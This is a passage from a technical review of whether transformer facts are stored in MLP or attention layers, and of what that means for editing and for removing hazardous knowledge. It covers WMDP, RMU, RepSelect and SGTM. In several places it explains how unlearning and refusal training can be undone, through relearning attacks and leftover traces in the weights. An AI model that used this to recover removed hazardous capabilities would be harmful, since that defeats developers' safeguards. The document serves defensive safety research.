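| MixiT | 724,736 | 67% | 2.18 |

(One sentence of the paper swaps the figures for the frozen MLPs and the frozen query and key matrices. The formula confirms the version in the table.)

Dong and colleagues conclude that MLPs are largely responsible for memorisation, with a smaller contribution from learned attention. The accuracies fit that conclusion, but the experiments froze 395,520 weights in the MLPs and only 66,048 in the query and key matrices. Freezing the MLPs lost about 4.8 bits per frozen weight, while freezing the query and key matrices lost about 11. The query and key weights are unlikely to have held 11 bits of facts each. More plausibly, a head that learns where to attend gives the other weights better inputs, which helps them store more. Dong and colleagues likewise describe attention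 and MLPs as collaborating.

The low figure for frozen MLPs also depends on which weights one counts. If the four attention matrices are the same size, as they usually are, this model has about 132,000 trainable attention weights, and most of the other 263,000 must be in the embeddings and the output layer. If those other weights store none of the pairs, the model with frozen MLPs holds about 3.4 bits per attention weight, while the standard model holds about 4.5 bits per weight in its attention and MLP layers together. The gap then shrinks from a factor of 2.6 to 1.3. The standard model got every pair right, which gave it the highest possible score of 2.98, so it might have held more on a longer list.

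The model with frozen query and key matrices and MixiT both still train their value matrices. A head would most naturally store an association in these weights, so neither model tests whether attention stores facts. The missing experiment would freeze the value and output matrices and train the query and key matrices and the MLPs. A large fall in accuracy would suggest that the value and output weights normally hold some of the pairs, although accuracy could also fall because those weights carry information that the MLPs need.

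Comparing memorisation with retrieval from the prompt gives clearer evidence for a division of labour. In the retrieval task, the prompt lists up to 30 key-value pairs and then repeats one key, and the model has to give the matching value. Because the pairs change every time, the model can't store the answers in its weights. The model with frozen MLPs scored 100% on retrieval and 19% on memorisation, whereas MixiT scored 11% on retrieval and 67% on memorisation. Retrieval evidently needs attention that responds to the text, but doesn't need trained MLPs.

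However, where a head reads need not depend much on trained query-key weights. With those weights frozen at random values, the model still scored 97% on retrieval, because training could change the vectors that the weights compare. It also predicted ordinary web text almost as well as the standard model, with a log perplexity of 3.16 against 3.05 (lower is better). Nguyen and colleagues cite this paper under an earlier title that began "Attention retrieves, MLP memorizes". That phrase fairly describes which part each task depends on most, but it overstates what the frozen models show about storage.

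### Freezing attention in a pretrained model

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) took a partly trained version of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, and continued training it on its usual data. They inserted passages published after that data was collected, such as news reports and computer code. To measure memorisation, they gave the model part of a passage and counted how many of the following tokens it reproduced exactly.

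Huang and colleagues trained three versions of a model, updating only the MLPs, only the attention layers, or all the weights. When an inserted passage appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, the model with frozen attention memorised 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as the fully trained model. When it appeared once in every 50,000, neither partly frozen version memorised it. They conclude that MLP layers are strictly necessary for this kind of memorisation, while the model can largely reuse the attention it already has.

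The 80% figure is good evidence that MLPs can learn most of a new passage while the attention weights stay frozen. The conclusion that MLPs are necessary is less secure. MLPs hold 35% of this model's weights and attention holds 17%, so the attention-only version had about half as many weights to train. Both partly frozen versions failed at the lower frequency, which also suggests that the two kinds of layer learn faster together than either does alone. And exact wording is different from a fact, because a model can store the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle without being able to reproduce any article about it.

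Huang and colleagues also tried to find which layers had changed to hold the passages. They compared the model that had memorised them with a control model, which had the same training except for the inserted passages. They ran the control model and replaced some of its activations with those of the other model. For each MLP, they measured how often the control model then produced the next memorised token in three situations:

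- p_none: the surrounding activations come from the model that memorised the passage, but the MLP works on the control model's own input.
- p_in: the MLP also receives its input from the model that memorised the passage, but processes it with the control model's weights.
- p_out: the MLP's output comes directly from the model that memorised the passage.

They combined these into one ratio:

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

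If the three rates were 10%, 25% and 60%, R would be 15/50, or 30%. The control model's MLP would then reproduce 30% of the effect, and the other 70% would depend on weights that changed when the model learned the passage. Huang and colleagues calculated the same ratio for attention layers.

For most layers of both kinds, R was above 50%, so the model was mostly reusing calculations it had learned from other text. The main exceptions were the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention in layers 1 and 4, where R was about 30%. Huang and colleagues think these layers probably store memorised information. This is some of the better evidence for storage in attention, because it comes from a pretrained language model and applies the same test to both kinds of layer. But training could have changed which tokens those heads attend to without changing what they output for a given token. Repeating the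 test with only the value-output matrices exchanged would distinguish these two explanations.

### Putting old MLPs beside new attention

Nguyen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on one set of random bit strings and then on a second. A hybrid of the MLP weights from before the second round of training and the attention weights from after it could still recall the first set better than chance. They show how much it recalled only in a plot and give no number in the text. Chance is 50% for single bits, and they count a string as memorised only at 90% accuracy, so "better than chance" could mean anything from slight to nearly complete recall. They don't report the opposite swap, with new MLP weights and old attention weights.

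Even an exact figure would not show what share of the memories the MLP holds. Suppose the original model got 95% of the bits right and the hybrid got 75%. The old attention weights might have held part of what was lost, or the new ones might encode the strings slightly differently, so that the old MLP could only partly decode them. A reverse swap would be similarly ambiguous, but the two results together would be much more informative than either alone.

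Other experiments in the paper support the idea of a shared code. Nguyen and colleagues gave the models new strings and used a linear classifier to try to identify each string from the attention output. Its accuracy passed 80% early in training and continued to rise. With the MLP output, accuracy stayed well below 50% and later fell. Attention had therefore learned a way to encode strings that were not in its training data. They also copied the model at regular intervals, froze the copy's attention, and trained only its MLP on new strings. These copies learned more when the attention output made the strings easier to tell apart.

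This explains why attention can be essential to memory without storing any particular string. It also helps explain why the models learned the second set of strings faster than the first, since they could keep the general code and replace only the associations. The largest one-layer models learned some of the second set after seeing them once.

Nguyen and colleagues also varied the MLP's width. Performance fell sharply when the MLP had fewer neurons than the residual stream had dimensions, but adding neurons beyond that number helped only slightly. Allen-Zhu and Li's small MLPs have exactly that many neurons, which may be why shrinking the MLPs did much less harm than removing them.

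### MLPs built to be replaced

The usual editing methods change a few directions in an existing matrix. If an MLP held all of a model's facts and nothing else, an engineer could instead replace it with one that holds a corrected list of facts. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues built a transformer in which this replacement works in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025).

They make an MLP that maps each key to its value, either by calculating its weights or by training it separately. They then freeze this MLP, insert it into a one-layer transformer, and train the rest of the model to use it. In the basic task, a key appears among meaningless tokens, and the model has to produce the matching value at the end. Attention has to find the key and pass it to the MLP.

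A correct answer does not prove that the model used the MLP, because the attention weights could have learned the facts during training. Dugan and colleagues therefore replace the MLP with one that holds different facts and, without further training, test the model on the new facts. If attention had memorised the old answers, it would continue to give them. The model scored above 99% on this test after Dugan and colleagues had made four changes to the standard design:

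- The transformer and the MLP use the same embeddings.
- The model has no residual connections, so information can't bypass the MLP.
- The normalisation step before the MLP is frozen.
- The value and output matrices of attention are frozen as identity matrices, which copy a vector without changing it.

The last change prevents those matrices from storing anything. Dugan and colleagues report that the four changes together are sufficient, but do not claim that each is necessary. Their result shows that a transformer can work when its attention layers only move information and its MLP layers only store facts. But they imposed that arrangement on the model, so the result gives little evidence about whether ordinary training would produce it.

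They also varied how evenly the embeddings were spread out. MLPs trained on more evenly spread embeddings stored more facts, but the transformer could retrieve a smaller share of them. The key that an MLP receives from attention always contains some error, and when the MLP stores many facts, a small error can change the answer. An MLP's usable capacity inside a model may therefore be lower than its capacity in isolation.

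*MLPs are Hebbians* (July 2026), by much of the same group, developed the method further. Its editing experiment again used a one-layer transformer trained around a frozen MLP, this time on sentences about books and their authors. The researchers changed up to 10% of the facts and swapped in a new MLP that held the revised list. The editing score combines success on the changed facts, success on paraphrases, and accuracy on the facts that should stay the same. With 10% changed, swapping scored 0.999 out of 1, while the best conventional method, AlphaEdit, scored 0.550. The model's perplexity on other words rose by only 2%.

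When the researchers used an MLP with calculated weights instead of trained ones, swapping still scored above 0.98, compared with 0.847 for the best conventional method. In the 2025 version, swapping scored roughly twice as high as earlier methods and raised the loss on other words by about 3%.

Swapping has an advantage in these comparisons that it would not have in an ordinary model. To build the new MLP, the researchers need a complete list of the facts in the old one, along with the keys that attention uses to look them up. Nobody has such a list for a pretrained language model, whose MLPs also do other work, such as assembling words from their pieces. AlphaEdit and similar methods were designed for that harder case. The study describes its editing experiment as a proof of concept and leaves pretrained models to future work.

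### Why the faster learner may end up with the facts

Attention layers can store about as many facts per weight as MLP layers, but ordinary training may still put most facts in the MLP layers. A difference in how fast the two types of layer learn would be enough to cause this.

Consider a model that has to learn one fact. An attention layer adds a to the score of the right answer, and an MLP adds m. Both start at zero, and training increases each in proportion to the remaining error e, but at different rates:

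da/dt = r_a · e

dm/dt = r_m · e

Dividing one equation by the other shows that a/m always equals r_a/r_m. If the MLP learns three times as fast as attention, it ends up supplying three quarters of the score. Once the answer is right, e is close to zero and attention stops learning, even if it could supply much more of the score. If we train without the MLP, attention eventually supplies the whole score, but takes four times as long as the complete model.

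Real training is far more complicated, but this simple model fits several of the findings. It explains how a transformer without MLPs can do badly after 100 exposures and catch up, per weight, by 1,000. It also fits the result that neither kind of layer in Pythia-160M could memorise rare passages alone. However, it leaves out the MLP's dependence on attention for its input. Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments by Zucchet and colleagues in which attention circuits formed before the MLPs began to store facts. If MLPs can start storing facts only once attention provides a usable key, attention could have time to learn some facts directly.

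The split of facts between attention and MLPs should also change as a model nears its capacity. Once the MLPs can store no more, the error on new facts stays high, and attention keeps learning from that error. Many of Allen-Zhu and Li's models were trained close to capacity, so attention may hold a larger share of the facts in them than it would in a model with spare capacity.

It is hard to tell how much of its capacity a real language model uses. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. But web text also contains much that isn't worth remembering, which can reduce a model's capacity for useful facts. In one experiment, seven eighths of the training text described 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn about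 them. Capacity for the useful facts, at 100 exposures each, fell by a factor of up to 20. It did not fall when the extra text repeatedly described the same 1,000 people. These experiments measured each model as a whole, so they don't show whether the loss came from attention or from the MLPs.

Some facts also appear far more often than others in real text. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a well-known fact, such as the capital of the United States, could appear a million times in one pass through a large web dataset, while many other facts appear only a few times. If MLPs have the greatest advantage early in learning, rare facts should depend on them more than famous ones do. None of these experiments tests that prediction in a pretrained language model.

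Invented biographies and random pairs also differ from real knowledge in that each fact is independent of the rest. A model trained on real text can use the fact that a city is in Japan to guess its language, currency and typical names. Its attention layers also have to handle grammar and long documents, which may leave them less room for facts than in a model trained only on short, formulaic biographies.

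The one-layer models are also limited because their attention comes before their MLP, so no attention head receives an MLP's output. In GPT-2 XL, the heads that seemed to link Chicago with Illinois received subject representations to which earlier MLPs had already added information. Swapping the MLP in a one-layer model can't show whether heads like these store facts, because the model has none.

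## Removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model

Language models learn from text that includes material useful for building weapons or breaking into computer systems. Developers usually train their models to refuse requests for such material, but refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, and some users find ways around it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues for unlearning instead, because a model that lacks the knowledge can't reveal it even when its refusals fail. Developers can also filter the material out of the training data, but that doesn't help with a model that has already been trained.

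Unlearning has to meet a stricter standard than editing. An edit can succeed by outweighing the old answer, even if some weights still favour it. If unlearning only does that, anything that weakens the change brings the old answer back. This matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can train them further and the developer can't withdraw them. Knowledge that a method has supposedly removed can often be recovered, and *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known methods it tested prevented this.

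### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark measures hazardous knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions. The original paper describes 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) used a version with fewer questions, about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

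A public test of dangerous knowledge could help spread it. The questions therefore cover knowledge that precedes, resembles or forms part of the hazardous information, and experts removed any they considered sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. The two models they tested scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable proxy for the sensitive ones.

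The same paper introduced an unlearning method, CUT, which later became Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give the quantity that RMU minimises as

loss = ‖h_new(x_F) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h_new(x_R) − h_old(x_R)‖²

Here h is the residual stream at one chosen layer, before (old) or after (new) unlearning. x_F is text on the subject to forget, and x_R is ordinary text. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the model's vectors for hazardous text towards a meaningless vector, while the second keeps its vectors for ordinary text where they were. CUT differed mainly in its direction, which came from comparing prompts that describe the model as a novice with prompts that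 describe it as an expert.

The method changes only MLP weights, in the chosen layer and the two before it. Li and colleagues explain in an appendix that they focus on MLPs "as those encode knowledge in the model", so their choice of weights assumes the MLP account rather than testing it. The table gives their results for CUT as percentages of correct answers, where guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
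|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

Accuracy on hazardous questions fell almost to chance with little loss of general knowledge, but both models also lost nearly all of their harmless virology. One would expect this if the changed MLPs mainly recognise a subject and then scramble the vector. According to Dang and colleagues, the later layers cannot produce a confident answer from a scrambled vector, so the model gives a wrong or nonsensical one. In the Zephyr model they examined, the chosen layer was layer 7. The weights in later layers do not change, so any facts they hold are still there. Li and colleagues also trained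 linear probes on the unlearned models, and the probes scored only slightly above chance. But the probes took the scrambled vectors as input, so they could not detect knowledge that remains in the weights.

RMU works less well in middle and later layers. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the length of the vectors there, which can exceed c. When they scaled c to match that length, unlearning worked in most layers. The layer where unlearning succeeds is therefore poor evidence of where the knowledge was stored, just as causal tracing does not predict where edits work.

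### Changing the weights that look facts up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether the choice of weights to fine-tune affects how thoroughly a fact is removed. They used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, with facts from CounterFact and from the Google DeepMind study of athletes. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned each model to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. Other terms in the loss preserved its answers about the remaining athletes and its predictions of ordinary text.

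Guo and colleagues compared two main ways of choosing which weights to train. Output tracing selects the components with the largest effect on the final answer, and causal tracing is one version of it. Fact lookup selects the MLPs that add the fact to the subject's vector. For athletes, they trained classifiers to predict the sport from the vectors after each layer, and chose the MLPs where accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact answers are too varied for such classifiers, so they first found the heads and MLPs that write the answer directly to the output, then chose the MLPs that contribute most through those components. They matched the number of trainable weights between the two methods.

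Edits to the lookup MLPs carried over much better to a new question format. When the researchers asked about the edited athletes in multiple-choice form, models with these edits gave the new answer more often than models with any other choice of edited weights, by more than 40%.

Guo and colleagues also used a test that Deeb and Roger proposed in 2024 to distinguish removing information from making it harder to reach. They retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and asked it about the other half. Nobody can work out one athlete's sport from another's, so knowledge that returns for the second half must have survived the edit. Up to 63% of the forgotten information came back in models edited using causal tracing, compared with about 20% in those edited using fact lookup.

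The likely reason is that edits guided by output tracing mostly changed the components that extract the answer and left the lookup intact. After these edits, a classifier trained on the models' internal vectors could still read the original sport from early layers with almost 100% accuracy. After edits to the lookup, the original sport was harder to read than after edits to any other choice of weights.

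The relearning result comes only from the facts about athletes, because none of the models relearned the CounterFact facts, whichever weights the researchers had changed. When the researchers edited the models to give every player of one sport a new sport, most choices of weights worked about equally well. The main experiments also replaced answers instead of deleting them.

The lookup MLPs did better than a random selection of MLPs and better than all MLPs together, so their advantage does not come just from being MLPs. But the lookup set excluded attention weights by design, so this method could not have selected any attention heads that also supply facts. The study therefore shows that MLPs that look up facts are a better target than components that output them. It does not show whether value-output matrices would also be a good target.

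### Traces that remain in the weights

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for knowledge that unlearning leaves in a model's weights. They projected MLP value vectors in LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B onto the vocabulary and picked those whose top words clearly concerned one subject. For example, one vector's top words included "Harry", "Hog" and "wand". They then added noise to each vector and kept it only if the model's answers about that subject changed while its answers about other subjects stayed similar. The 285 vectors they kept form the ConceptVectors benchmark.

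After applying several unlearning methods, they measured how far each vector's 200 top words overlapped with the original list. They also compared the model's answers with its original ones, using a similarity score called BLEU. On both measures, 1 means no change. These are some of the results for LLaMA2-7B-chat:

| Method | Overlap of top words | Answers about the concept | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
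| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| NPO+KL, all weights | 0.980 | 0.195 | 0.298 |
| NPO+KL, second MLP matrices only | 0.983 | 0.245 | 0.303 |
| MEMIT adapted for removal | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Direct damage to the concept vector | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

The first three methods fine-tune the model to make the original text or answers less likely. They changed the model's behaviour a great deal but barely changed the concept vectors, even when training could change only the matrices that contain those vectors. Confining unlearning to the MLPs therefore does not ensure that it erases the knowledge stored there.

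Damaging one of about 352,000 vectors cut the similarity of answers about the concept to 0.462. Hong and colleagues conclude that the vector is crucial but that other weights probably hold information about the concept too. Their benchmark favours this kind of result because it includes only concepts that have a clear vector. They acknowledge that they examined only MLPs and that attention may also store facts.

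In a second paper with the same first author, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, investigated what such training does change. They unlearned ten concepts in each of the same two models, then restored parts of the original model, five layers at a time. They scored each restoration as

recovery = 1 − (error after restoring / error before restoring)

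where the error is the difference between the model's scores for the next tokens and those of the original model. Restoring the MLP value vectors gave a recovery below 0.001. Restoring attention outputs in the middle or later layers gave more than 0.3, and restoring neuron activations in the last two or three MLPs gave 0.8 or more. With both attention outputs and activations restored, recovery passed 0.9.

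Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changed how the models retrieve knowledge but not the knowledge they store. The result for value vectors supports this well. The other results are weaker evidence about particular layers, because restored activations also include the effects of earlier layers.

Some traces also appear in attention. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that certain attention heads stayed active after unlearning failed to remove its target, and it links directions in those heads' weights to the failure. But a head that only carries the leftover information, without storing it, would also stay active.

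Two papers from 2026 use a better reference point, a model that never learned the material. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) starts from the original model and replaces its vectors at layer l with those of the model that never learned the material. The resulting damage to the answer, D_l, shows how much knowledge that layer normally carries. Using the unlearned model's vectors instead gives a second value, D′_l. The score is

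depth = Σ_l D_l · r_l / Σ_l D_l

where r_l is D′_l / D_l, limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose D is 2 in one layer and 4 in another, and D′ is 1 and 4. The score is then (2 × 0.5 + 4 × 1) / 6, or 0.83, so a sixth of the knowledge is still readable. The method scores whole layers and cannot separate MLPs from attention. It also needs a model trained without the material, which is rarely available for knowledge from pretraining.

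*TULIP* (2026) passes internal vectors from a model that has learned a fact to one that has not. Beyond a certain layer, the second model turns those vectors into the answer as well as the first does. This is evidence against late attention heads storing part of the fact, because the second model's heads could not supply a part it never learned. It also supports Guo and colleagues' choice to change the lookup and leave the output stage alone. But the boundary layer varies widely between inputs, so a fixed range of layers will be too early for some facts and too late for others.

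### Newer methods and the choice of weights

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) compared unlearning on different matrices and found that the best target was the first matrix of each MLP, which holds the keys. Changing the second MLP matrices, or the query and key matrices of attention, mostly damaged general performance. The second matrix might have seemed the better target, since it holds the content on the key-value account. The paper's explanation is that only the first matrix can switch a neuron off, and that further training cannot update the weights of a neuron that is never active. If this is right, the content may remain in the second matrix but no longer be retrieved.

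Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, find that unlearning is easy to undo because existing methods mostly change directions that hazardous text shares with ordinary text. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the 50 strongest directions in hazardous biology text also accounted for 36% of the variation in harmless biology text. Further training on related material mainly changes the same directions, so it tends to reverse the unlearning.

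RepSelect therefore weakens the strongest directions before each update. For an MLP's input vector a, it computes

a′ = a − Σ_i (1 − λ_min/λ_i) (a · v_i) v_i

where v_i is one of the 512 strongest directions, λ_i is its strength and λ_min is the strength of the weakest of them. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its size. What remains is more specific to the hazardous text.

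Sondej and colleagues tested this on three models and five datasets against five other methods, including RMU, allowing every method the same amount of damage to ordinary predictions. After further training, RepSelect had reduced the probability of the unwanted answers by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of the other methods. For WMDP biology in Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability was 0.017 after unlearning with RepSelect and rose only to 0.033 after further training.

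RepSelect changes only MLPs. Sondej and colleagues say they did this for simplicity, and they leave attention to future work. They cite the athlete study as evidence that MLPs hold most facts, but facts about athletes are a narrow basis for deciding which layers to change when removing knowledge of biology in general.

Other recent results also suggest that the choice of direction matters. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that unlearning lasts longer when it changes the weaker components of a model's representations, even when the methods compared start from the same level of forgetting. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested a different defence on Zephyr-7B. After further training, accuracy on WMDP biology recovered to 63% with a standard method and to 36% with the added defence. Li and colleagues had measured 65.5% before any unlearning.

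*Where Identity Lives* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of MLPs with attention, using models that process images as well as text. The goal was to make the models forget particular people. Training only the MLPs that causal tracing ranked highest made the models forget a substantial amount about those people while preserving other knowledge. Tracing also showed a strong peak in attention, but training attention barely affected what the models knew about them. This favours intervening in MLPs, although the training method may simply be poorly suited to attention, and recognising a person in a photograph may work differently from recalling a written fact.

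### From single facts to dangerous abilities

Most evidence about where facts are stored concerns statements such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle", with a named subject and a one-word answer. Someone planning an attack would need many facts, the order to use them in, and the judgement to notice and fix mistakes. A procedure has no single subject token where an MLP could supply it, and a model may work out parts of it from general science that nobody wants to remove.

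WMDP covers only part of this gap. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a sequence of steps. The benchmark does test more than isolated facts, since about half of the cybersecurity questions (1,090 of 2,225) require interpreting code or network data. CUT reduced Zephyr-7B's total cybersecurity score to chance. But RMU and CUT disrupt the model's processing of a whole subject, so this result does not show that the skill was stored in the MLPs they changed.

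The question format is another limitation. Elhelo and colleagues found that models use largely different neurons and heads for the same fact in different formats, so a low multiple-choice score is weak evidence about how the model would behave in a long conversation or as an agent.

A complex ability might be easier to remove than its parts. If a task requires 20 separate facts and a model has a 90% chance of retaining each one, it has only about a 12% chance of retaining all of them. Li and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that removing knowledge of components reduces the danger of the whole. But the calculation assumes that the losses are independent and that missing facts can't be recovered. A user could look up a missing fact, and a capable model might infer it from the others.

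Sondej and colleagues also tried to remove behavioural tendencies, such as flattery and willingness to help with animal abuse. On the animal abuse dataset, each unwanted token was only 13% less likely after further training than in the original model. Over a 50-token answer, this compounds to make the whole answer about a thousand times less likely (0.87⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001). But the reduction per token is small compared with the results for WMDP biology, which suggests that methods tested on facts may be less effective against knowledge that is harder to list.

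### What each claim implies for removal

If the strict claim were true, an engineer could erase the knowledge by editing only the MLPs, leaving nothing for further training to recover. Under the moderate claim, the same method would leave some knowledge in the value-output matrices of attention heads, so a thorough removal would have to change those too. *FIT to Forget* (2026) ranks layers by their relevance to each removal request, then updates both the MLPs and the attention in the highest-ranked layers.

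If a fact is spread across many weights, changing a few of them would remove too little of it, and changing many would damage other knowledge. The rest of the model may also compensate for what is removed, as it does in knockout experiments.

The unlearning results fit the moderate claim if knowledge is spread widely within the MLPs. Methods that change only MLPs can remove a good deal of knowledge, which would be surprising if attention held most of it. But destroying a concept's clearest vector leaves many answers partly intact, and RepSelect works by making small changes in many weak directions throughout the MLPs. Models also lose harmless virology knowledge under CUT, which suggests that closely related knowledge is hard to separate, though part of that loss occurs because the method is imprecise.

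These results don't rule out the strict claim, because the knowledge that returns after MLP-only unlearning could come from MLP weights that the method missed. The success of MLP-only methods is also weak evidence against storage in attention, because a head can supply a fact only when it receives the right input. If an early MLP stops identifying the Space Needle, a later head that links the tower to Seattle will stop supplying that fact, even though its own weights haven't changed. Further training that repairs the MLP would then restore the answer without the model having to relearn the link.

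Researchers could separate these explanations by taking a model with unlearned MLPs and replacing its value-output matrices with those of an otherwise similar model that never saw the material. If further training then restored less of the knowledge than it did without the swap, and the swap did little other damage, the original matrices had probably held some of it. Li and colleagues' assumption about MLPs would then be wrong, and a developer who followed it would release a model with part of the hazardous knowledge still in its attention weights.

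## Choosing during training where knowledge is stored

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so it requires finding the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge. A developer who is still training the model can choose where that knowledge will be stored, or keep it out of the training text.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to make chosen weights learn chosen material. Ordinary training changes every weight slightly after each batch of text, in the direction that reduces the model's error, L. Gradient routing multiplies that change by a mask, m. In simplified form:

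change in w = −η · m(w, text) · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate. In ordinary training, m is always 1. If m is 0, the weight still contributes to the prediction, but that text does not change it.

To make knowledge removable, Cloud and colleagues use three steps, which they call Expand, Route, Ablate. If the aim were to remove the Space Needle, they would work like this:

1. Add extra neurons to some of the MLPs before training begins.
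2. Train on all the text. On passages marked as being about the tower, let the extra neurons learn and stop the original weights in those layers from learning.
3. Delete the extra neurons after training, then train briefly on other text to repair any general damage.

Their first test used a model with 28 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. The unwanted knowledge came from stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They added 64 neurons to the MLP in each of the first five layers. For the words most typical of these stories, they set the mask on the original weights to −0.75, which pushed those weights away from the right prediction.

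Leaving tree stories out of training gave the most durable removal when the researchers had marked all of them. When they marked only some, gradient routing removed more than leaving out the marked stories did, even after retraining on 64 tree stories. But gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

Cloud and colleagues explain the advantage by what they call absorption. Suppose the extra neurons have learned from marked text to recognise the Space Needle. When an unmarked article mentions the tower, those neurons respond and help to predict "Seattle", which leaves little error for the other weights to learn from. Another design, with one MLP for marked stories and another for everything else, failed unless every tree story was marked, because the removable MLP was switched off on unmarked stories and could not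 absorb anything from them.

The researchers also trained a model with 700 million weights, routing 20 words related to virology to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first raised the model's loss on both hazardous biology text (by 1.69) and ordinary web text (by 1.94). After brief training on web text and then on two biology passages, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology text, but only 0.03 above on web text. The biology figure barely changed when the researchers left the 20 routed words out of the measurement, so the neurons had stored knowledge beyond those words.

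### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). The original method blocks the learning signal at a neuron's activation. This stops the neuron's key from changing but not its value, because the signal reaches the second MLP matrix before the block. SGTM blocks the signal at the weights themselves, so it protects both matrices. It also covers attention and applies to every layer.

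SGTM sorts the training text into three groups. For a model that should lose its knowledge of biology, they are:

| Text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Removable weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the removable weights | The other weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

In the main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. In each of its 16 blocks, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. The model's width is 1,024, so each head has 4 × 1,024 × 32 = 131,072 weights, and 64 neurons have the same number (2 × 1,024 × 64). The removable part is therefore half attention and half MLP, and makes up about 1.7% of the model.

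Researchers tested how well SGTM copes with labelling errors by training a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing its knowledge of Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. Afterwards, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage into the remaining weights was therefore equivalent to training on about 0.7% of the unlabelled text. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

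For the Wikipedia model, Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter dropped articles classified as biology, and the strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of text equally well. A negative number means the method did better than ordinary training.

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General subjects |
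|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of related sciences than the strict filter did. It reduced general ability by about as much as training with 5% less computation would. The filtered models improved on general subjects because the same amount of training covered fewer topics.

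The removal also resisted further training on biology fairly well. The SGTM model needed 350 steps, or 92 million biology tokens, to predict biology as well as the unfiltered model. The strictly filtered model also needed 350 steps and the weakly filtered one 325, but a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP project, needed only 50. Part of SGTM's resistance came from its weaker general ability. When compared with filtered models that predicted general text equally well, it took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss also fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge was evidently easy to restore.

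The strictest separation also weakens the full model. Before the deletion, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation, so this setting is a poor choice for a developer who wants to offer the full version to trusted biologists. A looser setting raised that figure to 70%, and after the deletion the penalty on biology was still 88%. All these results come from small models and measure how well they predict text, not how well they answer dangerous questions.

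### Setting aside MLP neurons alone

If the strict claim were true, SGTM would not need to set aside attention heads. A variant in the paper's appendix comes close to testing this. It sets aside neurons but no heads, and protects only the first MLP matrix from biology text. This variant gave a worse trade-off between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge than either SGTM or the filters.

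The surviving biology may have been stored in attention, in the second MLP matrix, or in both, because the variant lets biology text change both. On the key-value account, the second MLP matrix holds the values. Another variant, which also protected the query, key and value matrices, still did worse than SGTM and the filters, so leaving the second MLP matrix and the attention output matrix unprotected was enough to make the results worse. A direct test would protect both MLP matrices and leave attention unprotected, but neither variant does this.

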